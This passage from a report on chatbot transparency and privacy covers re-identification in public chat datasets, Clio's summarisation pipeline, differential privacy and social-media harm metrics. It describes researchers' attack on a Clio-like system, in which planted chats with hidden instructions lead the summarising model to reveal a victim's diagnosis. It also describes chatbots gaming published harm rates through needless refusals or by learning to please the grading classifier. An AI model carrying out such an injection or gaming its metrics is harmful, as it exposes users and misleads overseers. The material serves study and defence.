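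Anthropic did something similar with the dating apps. It told Apple and Google in detail how the apps evaded their checks, and it notified the AI companies whose models the studio was using. In public, it described the evasion only in general terms. Anthropic does not say that it directly warned the 25,000 or more people who had been talking to the personas, and it may have had no way to contact them. Publishing the apps' names at least gave those people a chance to find out.

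Chatbots are harder to fix than most software. A company may block one wording of a request but miss a dozen others that work, and the blocked wording may still work on a competitor's model. Before publishing a method of evasion, even in outline, the company should therefore test variations of it and give other developers time to do the same. Companies can share these findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Sharing can't protect models that people have already downloaded, such as the Chinese ones that OpenAI's user claimed his colleagues were running, because nobody can force those users to install a fix.

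Private sharing also does little for public accountability. Even if OpenAI had told every member of the forum about the questions on poisons and biological weapons, the public would still have learned of them from the Journal. The companies can exchange the prompts in confidence and still publish how many there were.

Even counts can help wrongdoers if they are published too early. If OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had answered 30% of questions about poisons, some readers would take that as a reason to try, so OpenAI should fix the weakness before publishing the rate. A company that is secretly watching a network should leave that network out of its figures until the company has acted, since a new entry in a rare category could warn the operators.

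Delaying publication doesn't make the dangerous answers themselves safe to release, because correct instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the chatbot stops giving them out. The company should permanently keep those exchanges out of public reports, along with any list of the exact questions that produced dangerous answers. Government scientists could still read the exchanges in confidence and report how many of the answers were accurate.

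## Published chat logs and the privacy of the people in them

On August 4, 2006, AOL, then one of the largest American internet companies, put 20 million search queries online for researchers. More than 650,000 people had typed them over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but all the queries from one account carried the same number. The company deleted the file within three days, but other people had already copied it, and copies are still available.

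Two New York Times reporters examined the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, a small town in Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also looked up hand tremors and the effects of nicotine for friends who were worried about their health. A stranger who recognised her in the file could have wrongly assumed that these health concerns were her own.

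No single query identified Arnold. Re-identification, or working out who a de-identified record is about, usually depends on a combination of ordinary details. Suppose the invented insurance clerk lives in a city of a million people. His chats mention that he worked in insurance (one resident in 100), lost his job this year (one in 50 of those), is in his forties (one in five) and has twins (one in 40). If these details are independent, 10,000 people fit the first, 200 fit the first two, 40 fit the first three and only one fits all four. Software that deletes names and telephone numbers would leave all four in place. An editor could delete them, but a researcher could not understand the chat without knowing about the lost job, which is the reason for the conversation.

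### A million volunteered conversations

Researchers already have large public collections of chats. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously. The collection holds 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). The other well-known collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare different models' answers. It covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Its users consented by accepting the site's terms of use, and many people accept such terms without reading them.

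The publishers of both collections used software to remove names and other identifying details. WildChat includes each user's country and state and a hash of the internet address, which is a code computed from the address. The same address always produces the same code, so researchers can link conversations that may come from one person without seeing the address. AOL's account numbers linked Arnold's searches in the same way. *WildVis* (2024) describes a free search tool for both collections that can also show the pattern of a single user's conversations.

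The collections have been useful for studying misuse. LMSYS-Chat-1M's creators used it to build a safety test and to train software that recognises harmful messages. At Anthropic, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) sorted both collections by topic for *Clio* and found a large group of requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. But many visitors to a site for comparing chatbots are there to test the chatbots' limits, so this does not show that such requests are common elsewhere. In WildChat, a large share of the conversations were requests to write prompts for an image generator.

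Removing names left a good deal of personal information behind. *Trust No Bot*, a 2024 study by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, found identifying details in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests it examined in WildChat. People who want a letter translated paste in the whole letter, including what it says about other people. The study also found descriptions of sexual preferences and drug use, which aren't what software for finding names and addresses is designed to catch. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), WildChat's publishers later removed several sensitive chats. As with AOL's file, this didn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

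People in crisis are probably scarce in these collections. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, about 1,250 of WildChat's 2.5 million turns would contain such signs, but the real number is probably lower. WildChat's users came through Hugging Face, a website for people who build and try out AI models, and they had agreed to share their chats before they typed anything. Someone thinking of suicide who read the notice had good reason to use a different chatbot.

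Those who did confide in the chatbot rarely left a long record. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025 and, after cleaning, contained 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 hashed addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Some people will have used several addresses and others may have shared one, so the paper treats its results about individual users with caution. Even so, a researcher would struggle to find anything in this data like Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT.

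### Chats that courts and creditors can reach

WildChat's users agreed to take part, but chat logs can also be disclosed without users' agreement. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that are suing it for copyright infringement. The organisations want to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The people who wrote the messages are not involved in the lawsuit.

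The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. OpenAI delivered the 20 million that December, reportedly with so much blacked out that the court called the sample unusable. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the judge to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins (2026), *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,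 against New York Times*).

The dispute is about newspaper articles, but two parts of it bear on research into harm. The first is the redaction. The redacted logs were reportedly useless even for checking whether a chatbot copied an article, which requires little more than the chatbot's answer. Somebody studying how a delusion developed would need far more of the user's own account, including the parts most likely to identify the user.

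The second is the April testimony of a data-protection engineer at OpenAI who, according to Сизов, said the company had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the lawsuit began. OpenAI had argued that retrieving and anonymising logs for the court would be a heavy burden. If the testimony is right, OpenAI can strip names from chats on a very large scale. That doesn't make the chats safe to publish, because anonymisation that is adequate for a few employees under contract may not be adequate for public release.

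In the other dispute, Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It offered its platform for sale together with the data of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The data include users' chats, some of them with "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Each chat comes with the user's profile and internet address, as well as the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged.

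Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of its chat logs, arguing that the deal didn't limit how the buyer could use the data or require it to honour deletion requests. The first offer was for $10 million, from a company formed in Delaware one day before Character.AI chose it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users. The judge appointed a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who "will advise the court on the consumer privacy implications of any sale", according to *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

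The same bidder won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026.

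The company can exclude minors' chats only if it knows which users are minors. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that, according to the states, minors used the platform without adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. Many of their chats are therefore probably filed under adult accounts and will go to the buyer with the rest.

Character.AI presumably made the risk scores to protect people, but they are now part of a business that creditors can sell. That makes them the most awkward item for anyone who wants companies to study harmful conversations. A company that built a well-labelled archive of its worst conversations for researchers would create the same kind of asset, and lawyers could also demand it. It would be safer for the company to set a deletion date when it creates the archive and to state in the terms that no buyer may receive it.

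### Whether fear of exposure keeps people silent

If users think strangers may read their chats, some may stop asking for help. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. Carol Ford and colleagues published a randomised trial in 1997 in which 562 Californian high-school students listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised confidentiality in some versions and did not mention it in others. The promise raised the share of students willing to talk about sex, drugs or their mental health from 39% to 47%, and the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%.

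Some of the students heard an unconditional promise of confidentiality, while others heard one with exceptions, as an honest doctor would give. In the first group, 72% said they were willing to return, compared with 62% in the second. A chatbot company that explains when its staff read chats might also lose some users, but the alternative is to let people confide under a false impression. The students were also only predicting how they would respond to an imaginary doctor.

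There is also some evidence that fear of being watched changes what people read. A 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method of measurement, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in June 2013. Those readers feared the government, whereas a chatbot user might fear that an employer, a parent or a newspaper would see their conversations.

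Neither study was about chatbots, but chatbot companies could test whether exposure makes their own users more guarded. OpenAI could compare the share of conversations about suicide before and after a widely reported exposure, such as the news in September 2026 that contractors were reading users' messages. If that share fell but the share about cooking did not, that would suggest that people had become more guarded. OpenAI still could not tell whether they had turned to a friend, another chatbot or nobody.

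The effect on users probably depends on what the company releases. A national percentage exposes no one, and few users would change what they type because of it. Readable transcripts are much more likely to frighten people, even if the company publishes only a hundred, because every user can imagine their own conversation among them.

### How Clio turns conversations into summaries

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn from chats without having staff read them. In its ordinary form it has four main steps.

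1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings. Clio discards any group that contains too few accounts or conversations.
3. A second model gives each remaining group a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

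Clio might summarize the clerk's request for a short story as "the user wants a scene about a conflict at work". It would then group the request with many similar ones under a title such as "Write fiction about workplace disputes". An analyst would see the title and the size of the group but nothing about the clerk.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, with topics such as drug manufacture and the glorification of violence, its accuracy was 84%, which is the relevant figure for a report on harm. The researchers attribute some of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing convincing examples.

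They also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors were mostly in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A count based on such summaries could make harmful use look slightly more common than it is.

Tamkin and colleagues had a model grade text for privacy from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final descriptions scored below 4. That is encouraging, but the final result rests on far fewer descriptions than conversations. If each description covered a group of 100 conversations, as the researchers assume when they estimate Clio's running costs, there were only about 50 descriptions.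 Finding no failures in 50 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

Clio has a more basic limitation for studying harm. Tamkin and colleagues write that it is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as one extreme case of misuse. This is because Clio's second step discards any group of one. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for dangerous users, it switches off two of the protections that make the results fit to share, the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts.

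Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a spring 2026 pilot in which three outside research institutions designed and ran their own studies using the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Teams from Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations, and the evaluation organization METR studied about the same number from Anthropic's programming tool, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's staff checked every group by hand before sharing the results, and the researchers did not get the conversations themselves.

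### An attack that uses the minimum group size

Annamalai and colleagues found a way to make a system like Clio reveal one person's secret. They tested the method on a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented patients, and told Anthropic what they had found.

The attacker already knows a little about the victim, such as age, sex and one symptom, and wants to know the diagnosis. Suppose the system discards groups of fewer than 50 chats to protect privacy. The attacker plants 49 chats that mention the victim's age, sex and symptom, so that the software is likely to group them with the victim's own chat. If it does, the group reaches 50 and gets a description, and the attacker learns that the victim's chat is there. Otherwise, the group is discarded. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions telling the model that writes the description to name the disease in the remaining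 chat.

The researchers mixed 100 invented patients' chats with 1,000 chats sampled from WildChat and ran Clio's steps on several families of models. The table gives the results for the families on which the attack worked best and worst. In the cautious version, the attacker answers only when the description names a disease.

| | Qwen models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses from guessing alone | 22% | 22% |
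| Right diagnoses with the attack | 71% | 34% |
| Cautious version: share of patients for whom it gave an answer | 65% | 17% |
| Cautious version: share of those answers that were right | 98.4% | 100% |

The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract comes from the Qwen models. Clio's designers wrote its instructions for Claude, and with Claude the attack exposed far fewer people, but the attacker could be sure of every answer the attack gave. When the researchers had a language model read the descriptions instead of searching them for keywords, the success rate rose from 71% to 81% with Qwen and from 34% to 39% with Claude. A description can therefore reveal a diagnosis without naming the disease.

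The main tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but the researchers tested it separately and found that it missed major leaks. They also wrote a stealthier version of the attack, in which the description looks like a harmless request for a paper on COVID-19 and a second disease, which is the one the victim has.

A real attack on an ordinary sample would be much harder. With 100,000 chats in the system and an attacker who knew five of the victim's symptoms, the attack on Claude models gave an answer for only 2% of patients. Sampling would also get in the attacker's way. If Anthropic had drawn one in every 400 conversations for a study, an attacker would have to plant about 19,600 chats to get 49 into the sample, and even then the chance that the sample included the victim's chat would be only 1 in 400.

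A study of harmful conversations would offer less protection of this kind, even though the people in them have the most to lose. If researchers asked for every chat that Anthropic had flagged for suicide risk in a given month, the sample would be small and would certainly include the victim's chat if the software had flagged it. The attacker would need to plant only 49 chats that set off the same flag.

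Anthropic told the researchers that it was working on better filters and restricting access. According to its own audit of the pilot, testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover the case where an outsider both plants chats and reads the results, which becomes more likely as more outsiders gain access. They think only a formal guarantee would be enough.

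### Noise that hides one person

The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. The idea is to add randomness to a result, so that it would look almost the same whether or not any particular person was in the data. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the result, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private at level ε if, for every such D, D′ and S,

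Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.718 times as likely with a person's data as without them. An employer who thought there was a 50% chance that a certain employee was among the suicidal users in a published count could, at most, raise that to 73% after seeing the figure.

For a count of people, a company can do this by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution. At ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and changes the count by no more than 3 in 95% of cases.

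| True count | Published figure, 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 1,199,997 to 1,200,003 | 0.00025% |
| 200 | 197 to 203 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 100% |

Adding random noise of about three to a count, to protect privacy, would barely affect the estimate that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, because the software that flags them makes far larger errors. If OpenAI published the number behind its "over 200" police referrals with the same noise, readers would know it to within about 1.5%. Privacy is therefore a poor reason for withholding national totals.

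Added noise matters more when the true count is small, such as 3. A reader who sees a published figure of 5 can't tell whether the true count is 3, 5 or 7. The noise is meant to create this uncertainty, but it also makes the figure useless to anyone who wants to know whether a new kind of harm has appeared in a small country.

Repeated publication makes the problem worse. Suppose the same three people stay in the count all year and the company publishes it every week with fresh noise. Anyone can average the 52 figures, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.2 and reveals the 3 again. To make a full year of reports as protective as a single report at ε = 1, the company would need weekly noise with a standard deviation of about 74. The count of 1.2 million would still be accurate to within a small fraction of 1%, but the count of 3 would be lost in the noise. Counting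 conversations instead of people also requires more noise, because one person can have many conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply differential privacy to Clio because Clio produces descriptions in words. Annamalai and colleagues mention another system, Urania, that does offer a formal privacy guarantee. But no technical improvement would make such a guarantee compatible with describing a single case, because a description of what one user said to a chatbot depends entirely on that user's data, and differential privacy doesn't allow that dependence.

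### What is left for rare cases

The rarest conversations are often the ones people most want to learn from, like those of the Tumbler Ridge attacker. For these, a company can ask for consent, let a few researchers read the logs in a secure place, or publish a written summary.

Consent is the simplest basis for publishing a chat to defend, as with the harmed users who gave their transcripts to researchers. But a chat can describe people who never agreed to anything, such as a husband, a therapist or the friends whose illnesses Arnold looked up. A user who has died cannot agree either, and parents and a spouse may disagree about what to release. Consent to publication is also practically impossible to take back. It would be kinder to ask first for permission to show the chat to a few researchers, and to ask about publication later, when the person is well enough to think about it.

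With a secure research room, like the data clean rooms Nicholas suggested, developers would not need to release a copy of the chat logs. Government statistics offices have used such rooms for decades to let researchers work with tax and census records. Researchers apply with a specific question and can take out only results that staff have checked for small counts and identifying details. Inside the room, they could read even long conversations in full.

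The room doesn't protect users from the researchers themselves, who might recognise somebody. If the company runs the room, it can turn away critics or refuse awkward questions. If a university or public body runs it, a second organisation holds the chats, and a court could order that organisation to hand them over. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by barring the use of research copies in lawsuits. Anyone with a good claim could still demand the original from the company.

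Developers can publish written summaries for anyone to read. Someone with access to the log describes what the user asked, what the chatbot replied and what the company did, while leaving out or changing identifying details. NASA removes identities from pilots' reports for a similar reason. In the clerk's case, a summary could change insurance to banking and leave out the twins without affecting the point. The writer should say which kinds of detail have changed, or a researcher might draw conclusions from an invented occupation.

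Before a company publishes a summary of a conversation, somebody should test whether the people in it can be identified. British data-protection guidance describes a "motivated intruder" test of whether a determined person with ordinary skills and public sources could work out who a record is about. The company could give such a person the draft summary, a few days and an internet connection, and rewrite the summary if they identify anyone. An outsider with access to the full log should also check that the summary is accurate and includes the chatbot's worst replies.

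Summaries work best for cases that never reached the news. If a user has killed someone, or if newspapers covered the user's death, people will recognize whose conversation it was even if the company changes details such as the user's occupation. The company then has to ask the family for permission to publish the log, or share it only with investigators and researchers who can read it in confidence.

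## Social media transparency reports and how numbers can be gamed

A company can publish national totals without exposing any user, but it still decides what to count. Social media companies have made that choice for more than a decade, and outsiders have found several of their figures misleading, though the numbers themselves were usually accurate.

### How platforms came to publish figures

Google published the first transparency report of this kind in 2010, on governments' requests to remove content or hand over user information. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) states that six companies produced such reports in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The early reports mostly covered government demands. In 2015 the online marketplace Etsy became the first company to report how it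 enforced its own rules, and 88 technology companies had published a report of some kind by 2021. New voluntary reporting has declined steeply since then.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published the best-known figures on harmful content. Its Community Standards Enforcement Report relies on three measures:

- Content actioned is the number of items that the company removed or otherwise acted on, for example by putting a warning over them.
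- The proactive rate is the share of those items that the company found before any user reported them.
- Prevalence is the estimated share of all views that were views of content breaking the rules.

To estimate prevalence, reviewers label a random sample of views. Meta's *Prevalence*, a page on its method, explains that the company counts views rather than posts because some posts reach far more people than others. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave the company's first estimate for hate speech, which was 0.10% to 0.11% of views from July to September 2020. Meta describes such ranges as 95% confidence intervals. A simple random sample would need about 1.6 million labelled views to produce an interval that narrow, but Meta needs fewer because it samples more heavily where violations are more likely. For very rare violations, it gives only an upper limit.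 For example, finding no violations in a sample of 7,500 views would support a limit of 0.04%.

The three measures can move in different directions. In this invented example, a platform has a billion views each quarter. A harmful post gets 10 views before the platform removes it, or 500 if the platform misses it.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
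| Removed | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| Removed before a user report | 7,200 (90%) | 14,250 (95%) |
| Missed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Views of harmful posts | 1,080,000 | 2,650,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.11% | 0.27% |

Removals nearly doubled and the proactive rate improved, but users saw about two and a half times as much harmful material. A press release that reported only the first two measures would be accurate but would omit this increase.

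Facebook itself made this argument in October 2021, when journalists were using leaked documents to question its record. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), the company's vice president of integrity, wrote that its proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He asked readers to judge the company on prevalence, which had fallen to 0.05%. A chatbot company that reports only bans, flags and referrals is publishing the kind of figure he told people not to rely on.

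### Changing the definition or the method

Prevalence still depends on what counts as a violation. In 2020 Facebook stopped classing "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, a public log of such changes, the company recalculated its removal figures for the three previous quarters so the trend did not show a false drop. The totals were still lower than readers who consider such content hate speech might have expected.

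In early 2025 Meta made a much larger change, rewriting its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people and ending proactive searches for all but the most serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta then removed significantly fewer posts for hateful content. Some of the posts it no longer removed were now allowed, while others still broke the rules but stayed up. The number of removals can't show how many posts were in each group, but Meta could find out by labelling one sample under both the old and new rules.

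Changes in labelling can also move a figure, even when the rules stay the same. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose on Facebook and Instagram for nudity and for violent content, and on Facebook for bullying. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work (The Post Millennial, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*). The explanation may well be right, but readers cannot tell from it whether users saw more of this material than before. OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis have the same problem whenever its classifiers change.

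Meta handled an earlier change better. At the end of 2022 it stopped counting a removal as proactive if a user had also reported the item before Meta acted, and it published the old and new versions of the proactive rate side by side for two quarters. A year later it stopped treating a user's report about a post as a report about the comments under it. This raised the proactive rate for several kinds of violation, though Meta's software had not become any better at finding them.

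### Choosing the denominator

Meta reported that hate speech accounted for ten or eleven of every 10,000 views. In a complaint on behalf of 33 American states, lawyers compared that figure with an internal Meta survey in which 17.6% of Facebook users and 19.3% of Instagram users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination, according to Social Media Today. The states accused Meta of promoting the low figure and leaving the survey out of its reports.

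Both figures can be correct. If every view has a 0.105% chance of showing hate speech, and the chances are independent, somebody who looks at 184 posts has a 17.6% chance of seeing some. The survey also asked about discrimination and let users judge for themselves, which would raise its result. The share of views is better for tracking how well Facebook's moderation works, while the share of people is closer to what a parent wants to know. No jury decided whether publishing only the share of views was deceptive, because Meta settled with 47 states in August 2026 (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026).

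Meta's figures on its own mistakes raise the same problem. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. It also said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so as many as one removal in ten on Facebook and one in eight on Instagram may have been a mistake. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. If it halves its removals and the same share of them are wrong, its wrongful removals halve too.

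A chatbot company could use the same denominator to make its flags look reliable. In the earlier hypothetical search for users with signs of psychosis or mania, the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unaffected users, but 61% of its flags were wrong.

### Facebook's missing quarter and missing users

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States from April to June. Two days later the New York Times revealed that the company had prepared a similar report for January to March and held it back. Tech Policy Press' *Q1 2021 Facebook Content Transparency Report* quotes the Times as saying that, according to internal emails, executives feared the earlier report would make the company look bad.

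The most viewed link in Facebook's shelved report, seen by nearly 54 million American users, was a news story about a Florida doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said the company had wanted to make "key fixes to the system" before releasing it, but admitted, "We're guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company." Facebook then released the report, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021).

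The story was accurate and said nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the death, although anti-vaccination accounts spread it. Facebook could have published the figure with that explanation. Withholding it gave people a reason to distrust the report the company did publish. Critics already thought that report was designed to reassure. It presented even the most popular content as less than 0.1% of what people saw, which the researcher Robyn Caplan took as an attempt to make disinformation look unimportant, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook transparency report turns out to be anything but*. On a service that large, a post with a tiny share of all views can still reach tens of millions of people.

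The following month, Facebook admitted a mistake in data it had given to academics through Social Science One, a research partnership. The data were supposed to cover how all American users interacted with links. According to *Addendum to: Research note*, in Harvard's Misinformation Review, Facebook had accidentally left out those with no detectable political leaning, about half of the total. Researchers had used the data for two years.

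An omission like this can badly distort a result. Suppose political news makes up 20% of the links that politically engaged users open and 5% of the links that everyone else opens. If the two groups open equally many links, the true share is 12.5%, but data that left out the second group would give 20%.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error by comparing the researchers' data with Facebook's public figures on its most popular posts, Feinberg reported in the Independent. Despite its faults, the popular-content report was useful as a second source. If a chatbot company gives researchers a confidential dataset, it should also publish some totals that the dataset ought to reproduce.

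### Goodhart's law and chatbots

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it is usually stated more generally as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People find ways to improve the number without improving what it was supposed to track.

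The easiest way for a chatbot developer to game such a number is to have the chatbot refuse. Suppose a company publishes the share of conversations about self-harm in which its chatbot gives a harmful reply. Under pressure to lower that rate, it trains the chatbot to avoid the subject. The figures for this example are invented and cover 10,000 such conversations.

| Main reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
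| Harmful | 200 | 20 |
| Helpful | 8,000 | 980 |
| Refusal, or only a helpline number | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Published harm rate | 2% | 0.2% |

The published rate falls by 90%, but 7,020 fewer people get a helpful reply. Some of them may turn to a friend or a doctor, others to a less careful chatbot, and none of this would appear in the company's figures. Facebook faced the same choice, and Rosen wrote that it set a high threshold for automatic removal because with a lower one it would have deleted posts by people describing or condemning the hate speech they had experienced.

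If developers published the rate of needless refusals alongside the rate of harmful replies, readers could spot this trick, provided the same reviewers judged both on the same sample. OpenAI's measure of "undesired" responses could cover both, but only if unhelpful refusals count as failures under the company's guidance.

Other methods would be harder to spot. A company could count millions of routine coding tasks as conversations, which would lower every harm rate per conversation. It could also train its chatbot to score well on the classifier that produces the published rate. This could happen unintentionally if engineers use that classifier to choose between versions of the model. The chatbot might then learn to use phrases that the classifier scores as caring without giving better advice. To guard against this, the company could keep the published measure out of training and have people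 label a fresh sample for each report.

### Audits and their limits

Facebook twice asked outsiders to check its content moderation metrics. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), a group of academics found the metrics reasonable and thought the company's method for checking the accuracy of its reviews was well designed, "if executed as described". The accounting firm EY later examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes EY's conclusion that they were "fairly stated, in all material respects", based on the criteria specified for the audit.

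An audit like this can catch arithmetic errors, false records and departures from the stated method. This is useful because Meta's log lists many errors, including a fault that affected several figures for three quarters in 2018 and 2019. But EY was not asked to judge whether Meta's definition of hate speech was sensible or whether Meta should also have published its user survey. Similarly, an auditor could certify the chatbot's 0.2% harm rate in the table above without noticing the refusals.

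Courts can consider what a company left out. In March 2026, jurors in New Mexico weighed several allegations against Meta, including that it had failed to disclose what it knew about how common content on teen suicide was, according to Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. In September, another New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. But a trial comes years after the figures are published, and it depends on someone obtaining the company's internal documents.

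### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, replaced voluntary reporting with legal duties. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties, including regular risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. In the United States, laws that compel companies to report face free-speech challenges.

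The Act made companies publish some figures that few would have volunteered. Bommasani and colleagues note that in the first round of reports X, formerly Twitter, reported over 2,000 moderators for English but at most two whose primary language was Italian, Polish or Dutch. Such staffing figures are easy to understand and hard to improve without hiring people, though they don't measure harm.

Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision, with the reason for it, to a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the worst. A shared reporting format therefore doesn't guarantee comparable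 data, but without one the researchers would have had trouble showing the inconsistencies.

Researchers have two routes to the platforms' data. The first covers public data, which anyone can see on the service, such as the number of likes or comments on a post. In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to this data. That brought the number of platforms facing such findings to four, according to EU Reporter (2025). In December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

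The second route covers private data. Applicants must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). National regulators decide who qualifies. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* points out that researchers have to request specific data without knowing what data the platforms collect. A researcher studying delusion in chatbot conversations, for example, would have to know that the company has a classifier for it before asking for the scores. Steven Adler could run OpenAI's classifiers on Allan Brooks's chats only because OpenAI had made those classifiers public.

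On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brought it under the Act's strictest rules. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) fits only its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations never involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, including harm to minors and to mental well-being. If the Commission agrees, researchers could ask for data on conversations about suicide or delusion. If it doesn't, the strictest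 European rules will apply to ChatGPT's search function but not to its other conversations, including those with people in crisis.

### What AI companies publish so far

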